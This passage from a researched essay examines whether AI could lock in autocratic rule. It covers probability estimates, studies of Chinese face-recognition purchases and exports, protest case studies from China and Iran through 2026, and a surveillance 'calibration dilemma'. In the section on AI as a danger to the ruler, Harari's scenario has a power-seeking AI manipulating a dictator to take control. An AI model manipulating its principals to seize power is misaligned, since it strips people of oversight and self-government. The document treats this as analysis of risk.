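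**Foreign suppliers.** A stolen or downloaded model can run without its maker's permission, but the machines it runs on wear out. A government that cannot make advanced chips must keep buying them, and a foreign supplier could stop selling, or could hide instructions in the software where the buyer's engineers could not find them. Whether this helps democracy depends on the supplier. A democratic government might demand reforms in return for chips, though it might prefer a friendly dictator. An autocratic one would probably want its customer to stay in power, but the customer might then last only as long as its supplier was able and willing to protect it. The communist governments of Eastern Europe had such a protector in Moscow, and they fell in 1989 when it would no longer use force to save them.

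**Stronger rivals.** Many autocracies survive next to states that could defeat them, because the stronger state would lose a lot and gain little by invading. 80,000 Hours notes that attempts to conquer large territories have been very rare for almost fifty years, although Russia's invasion of Ukraine shows that they still happen. If AI gave leading countries a much greater military advantage, they could remove a weaker government with fewer losses. That would make it hard for a small autocracy to last a thousand years, but, as in Venezuela, the fall of a ruler would not necessarily bring democracy.

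**Succession.** Autocracies already survive the death of a ruler nine times out of ten, so a new leader threatens the regime mainly if he wants to change it. An AGI could stop him, but only if the old ruler had given it power over his heirs before he died. The heirs would have every reason to oppose this, and to switch the AGI off once he died. The ruler might also hesitate, since a system strong enough to constrain his heirs could constrain him too.

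Life extension would avoid the problem, but rulers have so far failed to achieve it. 80,000 Hours recounts that Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan spent millions in state funds looking for a way to extend life, which reportedly produced only a yogurt drink. He handed the presidency to a chosen successor in 2019, and within three years the successor had taken most of the power Nazarbayev had kept. Although Nazarbayev failed to control what came after him, Kazakhstan is still an autocracy, and the change of ruler did not bring its people a free election.

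A small autocracy is therefore unlikely to meet every condition in *AGI and Lock-in*. It is much more likely to last another fifty or a hundred years, because that requires only loyal security forces, a supplier it can tolerate, and heirs who want to preserve the regime.

### One country and the whole map

MacAskill thinks a single country could use AGI to lock in its institutions within its own borders. It could keep them indefinitely only if it later came to dominate the world or kept a stable share of world power. China might be able to keep such a share, but most autocracies could not do so alone.

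A technology that made defence far easier than attack would help weaker autocracies. MacAskill notes that castles and trenches once gave defenders such an advantage, until attackers found ways round them. He thinks very advanced technology might make the advantage last. Every government would then be safe from foreign armies, but not from its own people or generals.

It is much easier for one autocracy to become permanent than for all of them to. Suppose each of today's 92 autocracies had a 90 percent chance of going a century without becoming a democracy. If these outcomes were independent, about nine would still democratize, and the chance that none would is about 1 in 16,000. For every country to keep its current type of regime, something would have to protect all the autocracies at once, and something else would have to protect the democracies.

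Autocracies could get that protection from a common supplier of AI or from a treaty. MacAskill describes agreements between countries that AGI would enforce, with each side able to verify that the other's military and police systems would comply. He is writing about preventing war, but autocrats could use the same method to guarantee one another's rule. However, a flaw in a shared system, or a change of policy in the country that supplied it, could bring down many governments at once.

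If only one country were locked in, its people would still have free countries to compare with their own, and perhaps to escape to. Other populations would keep their chance of democracy. The size of the loss would depend mostly on which country it was. China has nearly a quarter of all the people who live under autocracy, probably more than the 50 smallest autocracies combined. Freer countries might also disappear gradually, if democracies kept breaking down and none returned. Caplan thinks totalitarian rule would be most stable in a world without them, because leaders would have no evidence that a better way of life was possible.

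### AI as a danger to the ruler

The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks dictators have more to fear from AI than democracies do. In Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he says that an AI system seeking power in the United States would have trouble getting it even if it learned to manipulate the president, because Congress, the courts, state governors, the media and large companies could all resist. In a dictatorship, it might need to manipulate only one person. The Roman emperor Tiberius was similarly vulnerable after he withdrew to Capri, when Sejanus, the commander of his guard, controlled much of what he heard from Rome.

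Harari considers this kind of takeover far more likely than a robot rebellion. In archive.tw's *Yuval Noah Harari*, he says that all that is missing is for the people at the top to trust the algorithm enough. In his book *Nexus*, quoted in SuperSummary's *Nexus*, he writes that dictators are probably "the weakest spot in humanity's anti-AI shield". Fear keeps human subordinates in line but doesn't work on software, since nobody can send an AI to the gulag, as the reviewer in Philosophy Now's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari* remarks.

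Harari's argument is a good reason to doubt that a particular dictator could keep control for ever. It is a weaker reason to expect democracy, because people ruled by a machine that had gained control of their dictator would still have no vote, and might find the machine harder to remove than the dictator. They have more reason for hope if dictators believe the argument, because a ruler who distrusted AI would keep his weapons and police in the hands of people, who can refuse orders.

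AI could also give a ruler poor advice if its makers had trained it on censored news and falsified statistics, or had taught it to agree with him. But Caplan observes that officials in totalitarian states are afraid to report bad news, and software would have no career to lose by reporting it. MacAskill expects advanced AI to reduce the number of blunders that cause leaders to lose power. Since Treisman traced about two-thirds of democratizations to rulers' mistakes, even mediocre advice could make transitions to democracy less frequent if it was better than what rulers get now.

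Rapid technical change might destabilise autocracies before it made any of them secure. Caplan mentions critics of George Orwell's novel *1984* who argue that fax machines and photocopiers weakened communist rule by helping people organise and learn about the outside world. MacAskill expects AI to speed up invention enormously for a period, bringing new weapons and highly persuasive ideologies that could upset the balance of power. An autocracy would have to survive this period to reach the stability he expects afterwards. These dangers would also give its rulers an excuse for more surveillance, which some of their subjects might welcome.

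### Estimates of the probability

Published estimates mostly concern a regime that rules the world or much of it.

| Estimate | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Caplan, 2008 | A totalitarian world government arises within 1,000 years and lasts 1,000 more | 5% |
| Caplan, if the number of countries does not fall | The same | 0.1% |
| Caplan, if only one country remains | The same | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | A totalitarian regime entrenches itself, over roughly the next century | 0.3% |

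Caplan's 0.1 percent is the chance of a world government. It does not include the chance that dozens of separate autocracies last forever, so it is little reassurance to someone who expects the world to stay divided into many countries.

80,000 Hours puts the chance of a permanently entrenched totalitarian regime at about 1 in 330. It multiplies three guesses, which it stresses are very uncertain: a 25 percent chance that technology will make permanent entrenchment possible, a 25 percent chance that someone will then try it, and a 5 percent chance that the attempt will succeed, which includes gaining a decisive advantage over rivals. David Althaus, who has written about the risks from malevolent leaders, quoted an earlier figure of 1 in 30,000 from the same article. He thought a totalitarian regime was considerably more likely to control some significant part of humanity's future than to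 control the whole world.

MacAskill expects events this century to reduce the uncertainty about how good or bad the long-term future will be by about a third, mostly through causes other than human extinction or a takeover by AI. This figure is not the chance of permanent autocracy, because good institutions could also become permanent. He gives the liberal values of the American founders as a possible example.

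Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history, partly because advanced AI might make societies stable for billions of years. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he says the case for this lock-in is one of the weakest parts of his argument and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

The 80,000 Hours calculation can be adapted to a ruler who wants only to keep his own country. He would not need a decisive advantage over rivals, so his chance of success might be 50 percent instead of 5. That would raise the result from 0.3 to about 3 percent. An attempt is also more likely when dozens of rulers could make one, and if an attempt were certain, the result would be 12.5 percent. Both new inputs are guesses, and the result is the chance that at least one autocracy becomes permanent, so it is little guide to the risk in the other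 91.

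## Statistical studies of AI, protest and democratization

Economists and political scientists have measured some of AI's effects, but nobody can yet observe whether it makes an autocracy permanent. Most of their data cover face recognition, cameras and the internet between 2008 and 2023. The most careful work is about local unrest in China, and there is much less evidence on changes of regime.

### Police purchases after unrest

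In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Beraja, Kao and colleagues asked whether Chinese police buy face recognition because of unrest, and whether it then helps them prevent more. They took their data on unrest from the GDELT Project, a database that uses software to extract events from news reports. The data covered 9,267 events in China between 2014 and 2020. Only about a quarter were protests. The rest were demands, such as for material aid or a change of policy, and threats, such as to start a boycott.

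To find purchases, they searched 2,997,105 government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for any won by the 7,837 Chinese companies that make face-recognition software. Police and other security agencies had signed 28,023 such contracts. In one from August 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

Beraja and colleagues then followed each prefecture, an administrative area below the province, quarter by quarter. They measured changes in standard deviations, a unit based on how much a quantity usually varies. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, security agencies' AI purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, so the agencies seem to have been reacting to it.

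A fast-growing city might have both more unrest and more money for software, so the economists looked for unrest with a partly accidental cause. A thunderstorm can keep people at home but has no obvious influence on a police department's software budget. If purchases also rise after unrest that is predicted by the weather, unrest is probably the cause. The economists gave an algorithm 18 daily weather measures and a record of whether unrest had happened elsewhere in China that day, and it selected the combinations that best predicted local unrest. With this method, the estimated effect on purchases was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

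The weather strongly predicted unrest only in combination with unrest elsewhere, presumably because rain matters only on days when people are ready to protest. The result therefore assumes that stormy and calm prefectures would have reacted in the same way to a tense period in the country had their weather been the same.

Police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. A year after buying AI, they were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs. This change was modest, but a larger one of the same kind would make rulers less dependent on the obedience of large numbers of police.

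### Whether face recognition reduced unrest

Police buy AI where there is already unrest, so comparing unrest in places with more and less AI would be misleading. Beraja and colleagues instead used the weather again. They checked whether the kind of weather that usually brings more unrest led to less of it where the police had already bought more AI.

| One standard deviation more of | How much less the weather affected unrest |
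|---|---|
| Face recognition bought by security agencies | 25–29% |
| Face recognition and cameras bought together | 62–70% |
| Face recognition bought by other public bodies | about 5%, possibly zero |
| Unrest in the previous quarter | about 1%, possibly zero |

*Calculated from the estimates in AI-tocracy.*

Cameras without face recognition did not reduce unrest. The third row, which covers face recognition bought by hospitals, schools and public banks, is a useful check. If unrest had been milder only because some local governments were richer or better run, these purchases should have predicted milder unrest too. The result also held after the economists allowed for police hiring, and they found no similar pattern linked to local leaders' chances of promotion. But a police force that bought a lot of AI may also have recruited more informants or made more threats, which the data do not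 record.

The main estimate is not very precise. Of its four versions in the first row, two were statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level and two only at the looser 10 percent level.

AI reduced the effect of the weather on unrest by about a quarter, but it did not reduce unrest itself by that much. In average weather, a prefecture with one standard deviation more AI had only 0.008 standard deviations less unrest, which is almost no difference. That figure probably understates AI's effect, since police bought the most AI where they expected trouble. But this is mainly evidence that AI dampens surges of unrest. A ruler may care more about surges than about the usual level, because a sudden large crowd is more dangerous to him than a steady number of small ones. AI could also dampen surges while the total number of protests rose, and PRIO reports that the total has risen in China.

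Censorship could distort any count based on news reports. Beraja and colleagues respond that Chinese censors have mostly left news of local unrest alone, and they report that their own totals are close to Radio Free Asia's. They also found similar results for protests, demands and threats, though the authorities are more sensitive about some of these than others.

More seriously, the main analysis excludes contracts signed by provincial and central governments. In Xinjiang, where the state monitors the Uyghur population most intensively, the provincial government signed almost 40 percent of the security agencies' AI contracts. The study is therefore better evidence about ordinary policing in Chinese cities than about the harshest use of the technology. Its authors do not think AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

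### Sales to other governments

Contracts that followed unrest also helped the companies that won them. Within two years of its first such contract, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 percent, and some were for commercial customers. Companies also became three times as likely to start exporting. One probable reason is that police work gave them data, such as street-camera video, for training better software.

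This could matter to people under other autocracies, because their governments can buy the improved products. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021, compiled mostly from company websites and news reports. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. Prices are known for only about 5 percent of the deals, so a sale of a few cameras may count as much as a system for a whole city.

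Mature democracies bought more surveillance AI than other countries, with an average of 18 deals each compared with fewer than 9. But relative to its exports of other advanced technologies, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell AI to autocracies and weak democracies than to mature democracies. American exports showed no such tendency.

Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy from China in years of unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, the chance of a Chinese deal in the same year rose by roughly 7 to 10 percentage points. Mature democracies did not react this way.

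Elections tended to become less free and fair in countries that bought Chinese AI during unrest. Beraja and colleagues suggest that governments tightening their control bought the AI and weakened elections at the same time, and they do not conclude that the AI caused the decline. They found that these governments also bought more Chinese weapons during unrest. Elections also tended to get worse in countries that bought American surveillance AI during unrest, though that estimate is less certain.

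One comparison in the study comes close to testing the third premise directly. It divides 44 autocracies and weak democracies by how much Chinese AI they imported during periods of high unrest. One of the 21 countries that imported more became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that imported less. If these changes took place over the fourteen years of the trade data, the rates were about 0.35 percent a year for the countries that imported more and 1.7 percent for those that imported less. If AI caused the whole gap, its effect would be about as large as in the fewer-transitions scenario in "A calculation of what would be lost", where the rate falls from 2 percent to 0.5 percent.

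But six changes of regime are too few to support that conclusion. If AI made no difference and the six were distributed at random among the 44 countries, there would be about an 11 percent chance that the heavy importers had one or none. One more change of regime among them would have doubled their rate. Some of the six may also have been weak democracies that improved, rather than autocracies that became democracies. A government that responds to unrest with weapons and unfair elections was probably less likely to democratize whether or not it bought AI.

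### Comparisons across countries

*Why does AI hinder democratization?* (Chu, Chang and Lin, 2025) reaches the broadest conclusion, that advances in AI and in information and communication technology have held back democracy in many countries over the past ten years.

Their explanation is that these technologies complement what rulers already have, meaning that each is more useful together with the other. Software that finds patterns is more useful to someone with a lot of records to search, and governments can usually get more administrative data than civil society groups can. For example, a ministry could compare a face at a march with the photograph on every identity card, while the march's organisers could have the same software but lack those photographs.

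Chu and colleagues test three hypotheses statistically and prove in a formal model that if rulers have this advantage, better AI gives them more control over civil society in autocracies and fragile democracies. The proof assumes the advantage, but rulers may not have it with every tool. Face recognition fits the assumption well. A chatbot that drafts leaflets, translates foreign news or explains how to avoid tracking does not need government records, so activists might gain as much from it as officials do, unless the government can block it.

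Measuring AI and communication technology together makes the result harder to interpret, because the two may have opposite effects. Several studies cited in *AI-tocracy* found that social media and better communications have helped protest movements. A negative result for the combined measure would therefore not show how much of the harm came from AI.

The effect of AI is also hard to separate from the effects of everything else that happened in the same decade. Democratization had already slowed by 2012, so any technology that spread steadily afterwards would coincide with a poor period for democracy. Comparing countries with more and less AI avoids part of this problem, but those countries differ in other ways.

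In *Artificial intelligence and democracy*, Chehoudi compares 72 countries between 2010 and 2023, looking only at how each country departs from its own average and from the average for all countries that year. This common method removes the effects of lasting differences between countries, such as their histories, and of shocks that affect every country equally, such as a worldwide recession. He finds that more AI development goes with less democracy.

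The method cannot control for a change that happens within a single country. Suppose a new president spends heavily on AI surveillance and closes the opposition newspapers. AI and autocracy will rise together, even if the surveillance did not cause the closures. This is a realistic worry, because Beraja and his co-authors found in both studies that governments buy AI in response to political trouble. In China, they used the weather to separate cause from effect, but it is hard to think of a similar accident that would give one whole country more AI than another.

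Chehoudi's sample consists of countries that have published a national AI strategy. It may therefore miss autocracies that import surveillance systems without a broader plan for AI, and these are among the countries most relevant to this question.

*Democratization, state capacity and developmental correlates of international artificial intelligence trade* (Ünver and Ertan, 2024) found that imports of AI and other high technology from China between 2010 and 2020 were not associated with democratic decline in the countries that bought them. This does not necessarily contradict the study of exports by Beraja and his co-authors, which found a decline among countries that bought AI during unrest. A traffic-camera system bought in a calm year may have little political effect. But if AI imports are linked to democratic decline only when a government is already cracking down, the decision to crack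 down may matter more than the technology.

Much of this research also concerns countries losing democracy rather than autocracies failing to gain it. Chu and colleagues offer their analysis to explain recent trouble in fragile democracies. PRIO expects AI to help governments that are becoming more autocratic more than it helps long-established autocracies, because the former can now buy a ready-made system that would have taken decades to build. If that is right, AI's main effect would be to make democracies break down more often.

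A higher breakdown rate would still harm people now living under autocracy, because any democracy they gained would be less likely to last. In the two-state model, they would lose about 9 billion person-years of democracy over 50 years if the breakdown rate rose from 2 to 3 percent. People in today's democracies would lose about 11 billion, although there are far fewer of them.

### How long regimes last

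Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020), in *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, examined whether digital tools help autocratic regimes survive. The study covers more than AI, including internet filtering, such as China's "Great Firewall", and the use of automated accounts to spread disinformation. Democracy Digest, citing the same three political scientists, reports that the typical dictatorship ruled for about ten years between 1946 and 2000. Since 2000, the figure has been nearly 25 years.

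Digital tools may have contributed to this increase, but part of it probably occurred because short-lived military regimes became rarer and the third wave of democratization removed the weakest of the others. Also, police could not use face recognition on a large scale until well after 2000.

A fairer test would compare regimes of the same type and age that use digital repression to different degrees. Even then, cause and effect could run the other way, since a secure, rich government can afford a better firewall. Regime survival is also an incomplete measure of the effect on democratization, since many of the collapses that digital tools prevent would only have led to another autocracy.

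### From fewer protests to fewer transitions

Even a reliable finding that AI reduces protest would not show how many democratic transitions AI prevents. PRIO notes that many protests in China are about unpaid wages, seized land or pollution. If police used AI to stop a demonstration over wages, the workers would be worse off, but the country's chance of democracy might not change.

The number of protests also depends on what each side expects the other to do. *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2022) analyses this using game theory, the mathematical study of such situations. Governments decide how much to spend on preventing protest based on what they think their opponents will do, and opponents plan with that prevention in mind. A city could have many cameras and many protests because the government correctly expected trouble. Another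 could have few protests because everyone expected the police to stop them, even though people there were just as angry.

Preventing protest could also weaken a regime in one respect. *AI-tocracy* mentions an argument that news of local unrest helps China's central government discover what local officials are hiding. If AI kept people quiet without solving their problems, rulers might learn less about those problems and make worse decisions. Rulers' mistakes have often led to democracy, so this could offset some of what they gain from preventing protest. The offset would be smaller if rulers could also use the same systems to learn what people were saying in private.

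Regime insiders, rather than crowds, remove most authoritarian leaders, often through coups, as Yoo and Moon (2025) point out in *Digital Repression Beyond the Masses*. The paper studies how autocrats use online disinformation against rivals within the elite, a subject most research on digital repression has neglected. Face recognition in a public square does little to stop a general from plotting in his office. Monitoring his messages might, but the Chinese purchasing data don't measure that.

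To estimate roughly what the Chinese result could mean for transitions, suppose that AI prevented a quarter of those that depend on pressure from below, and that these make up about 55 percent of all transitions, the lower of Haggard and Kaufman's two figures. A transition rate of 2 percent would then fall to about 1.7 percent. Over 50 years, people in today's autocracies would lose about 9 billion of their expected 85 billion person-years of democracy.

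That would be a large loss, but far from the end of democratization. The true figure could be much higher or lower. Large protests often grow because each group of participants encourages the next, so keeping a few people away at the start might prevent the whole movement. But people with a grievance strong enough to threaten a government may protest regardless of the weather or the number of cameras.

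Transitions to democracy are so rare that measuring AI's effect on them directly would take a long time. Suppose AI halved the yearly rate from 2 to 1 percent, and that 45 autocracies had a lot of AI while another 45 had very little. Over ten years, the first group would have four or five transitions on average and the second would have nine. Chance alone often produces a gap of that size. The lack of a clear effect in the data so far is therefore only weak evidence that AI has no effect.

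### Older technology and the very long run

Nearly all these data predate current AI systems. Face recognition helps police identify who was in a crowd. Newer systems can also read and summarise what people write, which could help police act while a protest is still being planned. Their effect could be much larger than the one measured in China. But they could also help the government's opponents more than face recognition did, so the older estimates do not set an upper or lower limit on the effect of newer systems.

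China is also unusual, which makes it hard to generalise from. PRIO describes a dense network of neighbourhood committees, local officials and police stations that existed long before the cameras. When software identifies someone in China, there is usually an official nearby who can visit them. A poorer government might buy the same software but lack the people to act on what it finds. PRIO nevertheless thinks such governments may gain more from AI because they start with less. Testing this would require studies like *AI-tocracy* in several countries that import the technology.

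Data like these could not show that autocracy had become permanent, even if it had. If AI had already cut the transition rate to 0.1 percent per country a year, there would be about a 40 percent chance that none of today's 92 autocracies became democratic in the next ten years. A decade without a transition would be alarming, but researchers could not use it to distinguish a very low rate from zero.

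## Mass protest in heavily monitored states, 2022 to 2026

Individual uprisings can show whether people still gather under heavy surveillance and what happens to the government when they do. China and Iran are the most useful cases because both had large surveillance systems before the protests began.

### China's health codes and the White Paper protests

During the pandemic, phone apps gave people in China a green, yellow or red code meant to reflect their risk of infection. A red code could keep someone off trains and out of public buildings, or confine them to their home. In 2022, several rural banks in Henan province froze their customers' savings. When depositors set out for the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to demand their money, local officials turned more than 1,300 of their codes red.

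Red health codes stopped many depositors from travelling, but about a thousand people still gathered outside the central bank's branch in Zhengzhou, China, in July 2022. Men in plain clothes beat some of them. Within days, the authorities announced that they would start repaying depositors with smaller accounts.

Wider protests followed in the autumn. In October, a man hung banners on a Beijing bridge calling Xi Jinping a dictator. In late November, ten people died in an apartment fire in Urumqi, and many Chinese blamed lockdown barriers for trapping them. Crowds gathered in several cities holding blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no words to ban. PRIO points out that the movement against lockdowns had been growing for months despite heavy censorship, and that deleting a post can alert people that something has happened.

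On 7 December, the government dropped most of its restrictions. The protests probably hastened this decision, but officials had already begun loosening the rules on 11 November, the virus was spreading faster than lockdowns could contain it, and the policy was straining the economy. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) notes that the police also detained or pressured some of the protesters. The Communist Party gave up a policy but kept its monopoly on power, much as the elite in Acemoglu and Robinson's model makes a payment in a dangerous period to avoid extending the vote.

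### Iran from 2022 to 2025

Iran had bought face recognition before its recent uprisings. In *Eyes of Iran*, Abdelilah and Métézeau (2026) used leaked contracts to show that the authorities secretly acquired FindFace, a Russian program, in 2019. A 2021 contract covered live identification from 200 cameras. The Revolutionary Guards and the Ministry of Intelligence both used the software, which can also map a person's relatives and friends.

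Surveillance did not prevent the protests in Iran that began in September 2022, when Mahsa Amini died after the morality police arrested her over her headscarf. Security forces fired assault rifles and shotguns at protesters, and at least 551 people died, according to *Situation of human rights in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (Sato, 2026), a report by the UN's special rapporteur on the country. Cameras were more useful for finding people afterwards. In one case, a bank's camera filmed a man handing out leaflets, and security forces used the footage to trace his 13-year-old daughter to her school.

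The government then used surveillance to enforce the dress code. The Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, describes devices that intercept signals from nearby phones so that police can look up a woman's identity in government databases. Many women continued to go out without a headscarf. Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude from this that the cameras failed, but more women might have gone uncovered if there had been no cameras.

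### The uprising of January 2026

The next uprising, which was much larger, began in Tehran's bazaar on 28 December 2025 over the state of the economy. It had reached all 31 provinces and around 190 cities by the time the government cut communications, according to Iran Human Rights' *At Least 3,428 Protesters Killed in Iran; Serious Risk of Protester Executions*. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026) refers to millions of people in the streets, while Reuters' *Iran’s wartime hunt for protesters at home and abroad* (2026) puts the number in the tens of thousands. By either estimate, large numbers of people gathered in a country that had spent more than a decade building systems to monitor them.

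The authorities used those systems from the start. Some protesters received texts warning that the state had noted their presence at illegal gatherings. The authorities had probably located them through their phones, according to The Irish Times' *Iran turns to digital surveillance tools to track down protesters* (2026). The warnings may have kept some people at home, but the protests continued to spread.

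On the evening of 8 January, the government shut down the internet, mobile networks and landlines. Security forces fired on crowds with rifles, shotguns and heavy machine guns. The next day, the National Security Council reportedly ordered them to crack down "without any restraint". The blackout, which did not require AI, hid the killing and made it harder for protesters to coordinate. The government would have had less reason to cut off 90 million people if it could have identified the organisers from their messages.

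Estimates of the number killed differ roughly tenfold. The government's figure of 3,117 includes members of the security forces. Iran Human Rights published a count of 3,428 verified protester deaths, which covered only 15 provinces. By 15 February, the Human Rights Activists News Agency, which Sato cites as a conservative source, had confirmed 7,015 deaths and was reviewing another 11,744. TIME's *Iran Killed 30,000 Protesters in Two Days, According to Local Health Officials* (2026) quotes two senior health officials who said as many as 30,000 people could have died on 8 and 9 January alone. Iran International's *Over 36,500 killed in Iran's deadliest massacre, documents reveal* (2026) bases its higher figure partly on classified documents.

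About 7,000 deaths is a reasonable minimum, more than ten times the toll of 2022. The highest estimates rely on anonymous officials and documents that outsiders cannot easily check, but Sato also received figures in the tens of thousands, including reports from health workers and from families who had visited overcrowded morgues.

The killing ended the protests. The *IRN Country Bulletin Protests of December 2025 to January 2026* found only one recorded protest between 14 and 28 January. The conflict-monitoring group ACLED, quoted in the briefing *Anfragebeantwortung zum Iran*, reports that protests largely subsided after 8 and 9 January. The blackout probably hid some smaller gatherings from both sources. The regime survived because its forces were willing to fire, unlike the soldiers in Lisbon.

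Surveillance became more useful after protesters had left the streets. Officers searched people's phones for pictures of the protests and seized patient lists from hospitals. As internet access returned, the authorities used face-recognition and phone data to interrogate people for hours. A researcher quoted by The Irish Times said the government gets a long list of names and can visit each person a month or two later. Some Iranians said the software had wrongly identified them. Nobody has verified whether the authorities used FindFace in January, though a cybersecurity researcher who studied the contracts assumes they did. By mid-February, one human rights group estimated that the authorities had arrested more than 50,000 people.

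The regime then faced a war. On 28 February, American and Israeli airstrikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and President Donald Trump urged Iranians to take over their government. Some people danced in the streets. The next day, the Revolutionary Guards sent a text message warning that they would treat any disruption of security as cooperation with the enemy.

Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him within about a week. Mojtaba's whereabouts were still unknown in July, according to *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026). *With war likely over, Iranian rulers must face demands* (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026) reported in June that hardliners felt they had won the war and were confident they could stop any unrest by force.

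By October, there had been no further uprising on the scale of January's, and Reuters reported that fear was keeping people off the streets. Human Rights Watch (2026) and other groups concluded that the authorities were using executions to deter dissent. *Iran Executes Protest Detainees as Death Sentences Mount* (Rad, 2026) cites a rights group's count of at least 121 people sentenced to death over the January protests by November. People who expect the state to identify them have more reason to fear those sentences, so surveillance probably adds to the deterrent, but nobody can say by how much.

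Some dissent continued in a less exposed form. Iran International's *Security forces deploy as shops in western Iran strike* (2026) describes shopkeepers in several cities closing their businesses in September to mark the fourth anniversary of Amini's death. Shopkeepers who strike this way don't form a crowd that security forces can shoot at, but they are easy to identify.

### Governments that fell or lost elections

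Since 2024, protesters have brought down governments in Bangladesh and Nepal, and voters have removed one in Hungary. None of the three countries had as much AI surveillance as China.

**Bangladesh.** In July 2024, students began protesting against a quota that reserved many government jobs for the descendants of independence fighters. Sheikh Hasina's government could intercept calls and internet traffic through a national monitoring centre, but it had no camera network comparable to China's. It shut down the internet, and the UN human rights office estimates that its forces killed up to 1,400 people. The government fell because the army would not go on suppressing the crowds, and Hasina fled on 5 August. The Bangladesh Nationalist Party won an election in February 2026, in which Hasina's party could not take part. Of the three cases, this is the closest to a democratic transition brought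 about by mass protest.

In September 2025, Nepal's government blocked 26 social media platforms, and young people already angry about corruption protested. Police killed 19 people on the first day, and the prime minister resigned on the second. Protesters then used the chat platform Discord to discuss who should lead an interim government, and Nepal held an election in March 2026. The state had little AI surveillance, and V-Dem already counted Nepal as a democracy, so the protests did not overthrow an autocracy.

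**Hungary.** In 2025, Viktor Orbán's government passed a law that let police use face recognition to identify people at banned gatherings, including that year's Budapest Pride march. The organisers estimated that more than 100,000 people marched anyway, and the police later said they would not fine the marchers. In April 2026, Orbán's party lost a parliamentary election to the opposition party Tisza after 16 years in power. V-Dem had classified Hungary as an electoral autocracy, so the election may prove to be a democratic transition that did not depend on people protesting under surveillance.

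The two regimes with the most surveillance survived and the three governments with less fell, as the third premise would predict. But five cases prove very little, and the countries also differed in other ways. China and Iran allow no election that could remove their most powerful leaders. Hungary allowed one, and Nepal's government depended on a freely elected parliament. In Bangladesh, the army's refusal to keep suppressing the crowds was probably decisive.

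These cases show that surveillance has not made uprisings impossible, even where the state had years to prepare. They cannot show that future systems will also fail, because with the tools available in January 2026, people still had to do most of the work of repression. The uprising in Iran is also not a sign that the country is becoming a democracy. A regime that kills thousands of people to stay in power may look weak, but its subjects still cannot vote it out.

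### The calibration dilemma

Iran's government identified many people after they had protested. Finding them beforehand would be more useful to a ruler, but Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that AI cannot do this reliably for a whole population, because of what they call the autocrat's calibration dilemma.

A system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold of suspicion above which the police act. With a lower threshold, the system catches more of the regime's real opponents but also flags more harmless people, who may become opponents if the police mistreat them.

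Because real opponents are rare, even an accurate system can flag far more harmless people than threats. Suppose that 100 people in a city of a million are threats to the regime, and that a system classifies both threats and harmless people correctly 99 percent of the time. It flags 99 of the 100 threats, but also 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless people. The police receive 10,098 names, of which fewer than 1 in 100 belong to a real threat.

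A stricter threshold might cut the false alarms to about 1,000, but if it caught only 70 of the 100 real threats, the other 30 would remain free to organise. Anastasopoulos and Lian think China swings between these two errors, tightening control before politically sensitive dates and loosening it after a backlash. They give the sudden end of the lockdowns as an example, but it fits only loosely, because most protesters were angry about the lockdowns themselves rather than about software that had misjudged them.

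The dilemma applies to prediction much more than to identification. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works well when the police already have a suspect. In 2019, for example, the Moscow metro's surveillance system helped police find Nikolay Glukhin after he staged a one-man protest.

To identify protesters, the police can also combine kinds of evidence that fail for different reasons. Suppose a face-recognition program wrongly matches a photograph with one stranger in a million. A search through 90 million Iranians would return about 90 lookalikes. If only one person in a hundred had a phone near the protest that evening, phone records would reduce those 90 to about one. A protester could defeat the phone check by leaving her phone at home.

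### Whether better AI would solve the problem

Anastasopoulos and Lian give three reasons why the dilemma will persist as AI improves. Threats will still be rare, so even an accurate system will raise many false alarms. People will change their behaviour to avoid detection, and officials and vendors will continue to distort the information the system learns from.

Their claim that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events is true only if the error rate stays the same. A second check would remove most of the false alarms if it made different mistakes from the first.

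| Screening a million people, 100 of them threats | Threats found | Harmless people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One check, 99% accurate | 99 | 9,999 |
| The same check with a stricter threshold | 70 | about 1,000 |
| Two independent checks, each 99% accurate | 98 | about 100 |
| Two checks that share half their false alarms | 98 | about 5,000 |
| One check that wrongly flags one harmless person in a million | 99 | 1 |

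*The stricter threshold is assumed to catch 70 percent of threats and wrongly flag 0.1 percent of other people.*

Two checks are unlikely to be fully independent. A dissident's sister calls him often, visits his flat and reads what he sends her. One program might flag her for her calls and another for her movements, but both would be misreading the same relationship. The fourth row is therefore more realistic than the third, though false alarms still fall by half in it.

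Reviewing alerts is also becoming faster. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect human checks to create a backlog. If an officer needed two hours for each alert, the 10,098 names would keep about ten officers busy for a year. In a country of 90 million people, checking a new list every week would take nearly 50,000 officers. AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, can now read a suspect's messages, travel records and contacts and summarise the case in minutes. They may share some of the first system's mistakes, but they remove much of the backlog.

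People under surveillance invent code words, wear masks and meet in person, so a model trained on past behaviour may miss current opponents. But newer systems can be retrained more often and can interpret unfamiliar slang from its context. Avoiding surveillance also limits a movement, since an organiser who gives up her phone reaches fewer people. It can even attract attention, as in Xinjiang, where the police's data system flagged giving up a smartphone as suspicious.

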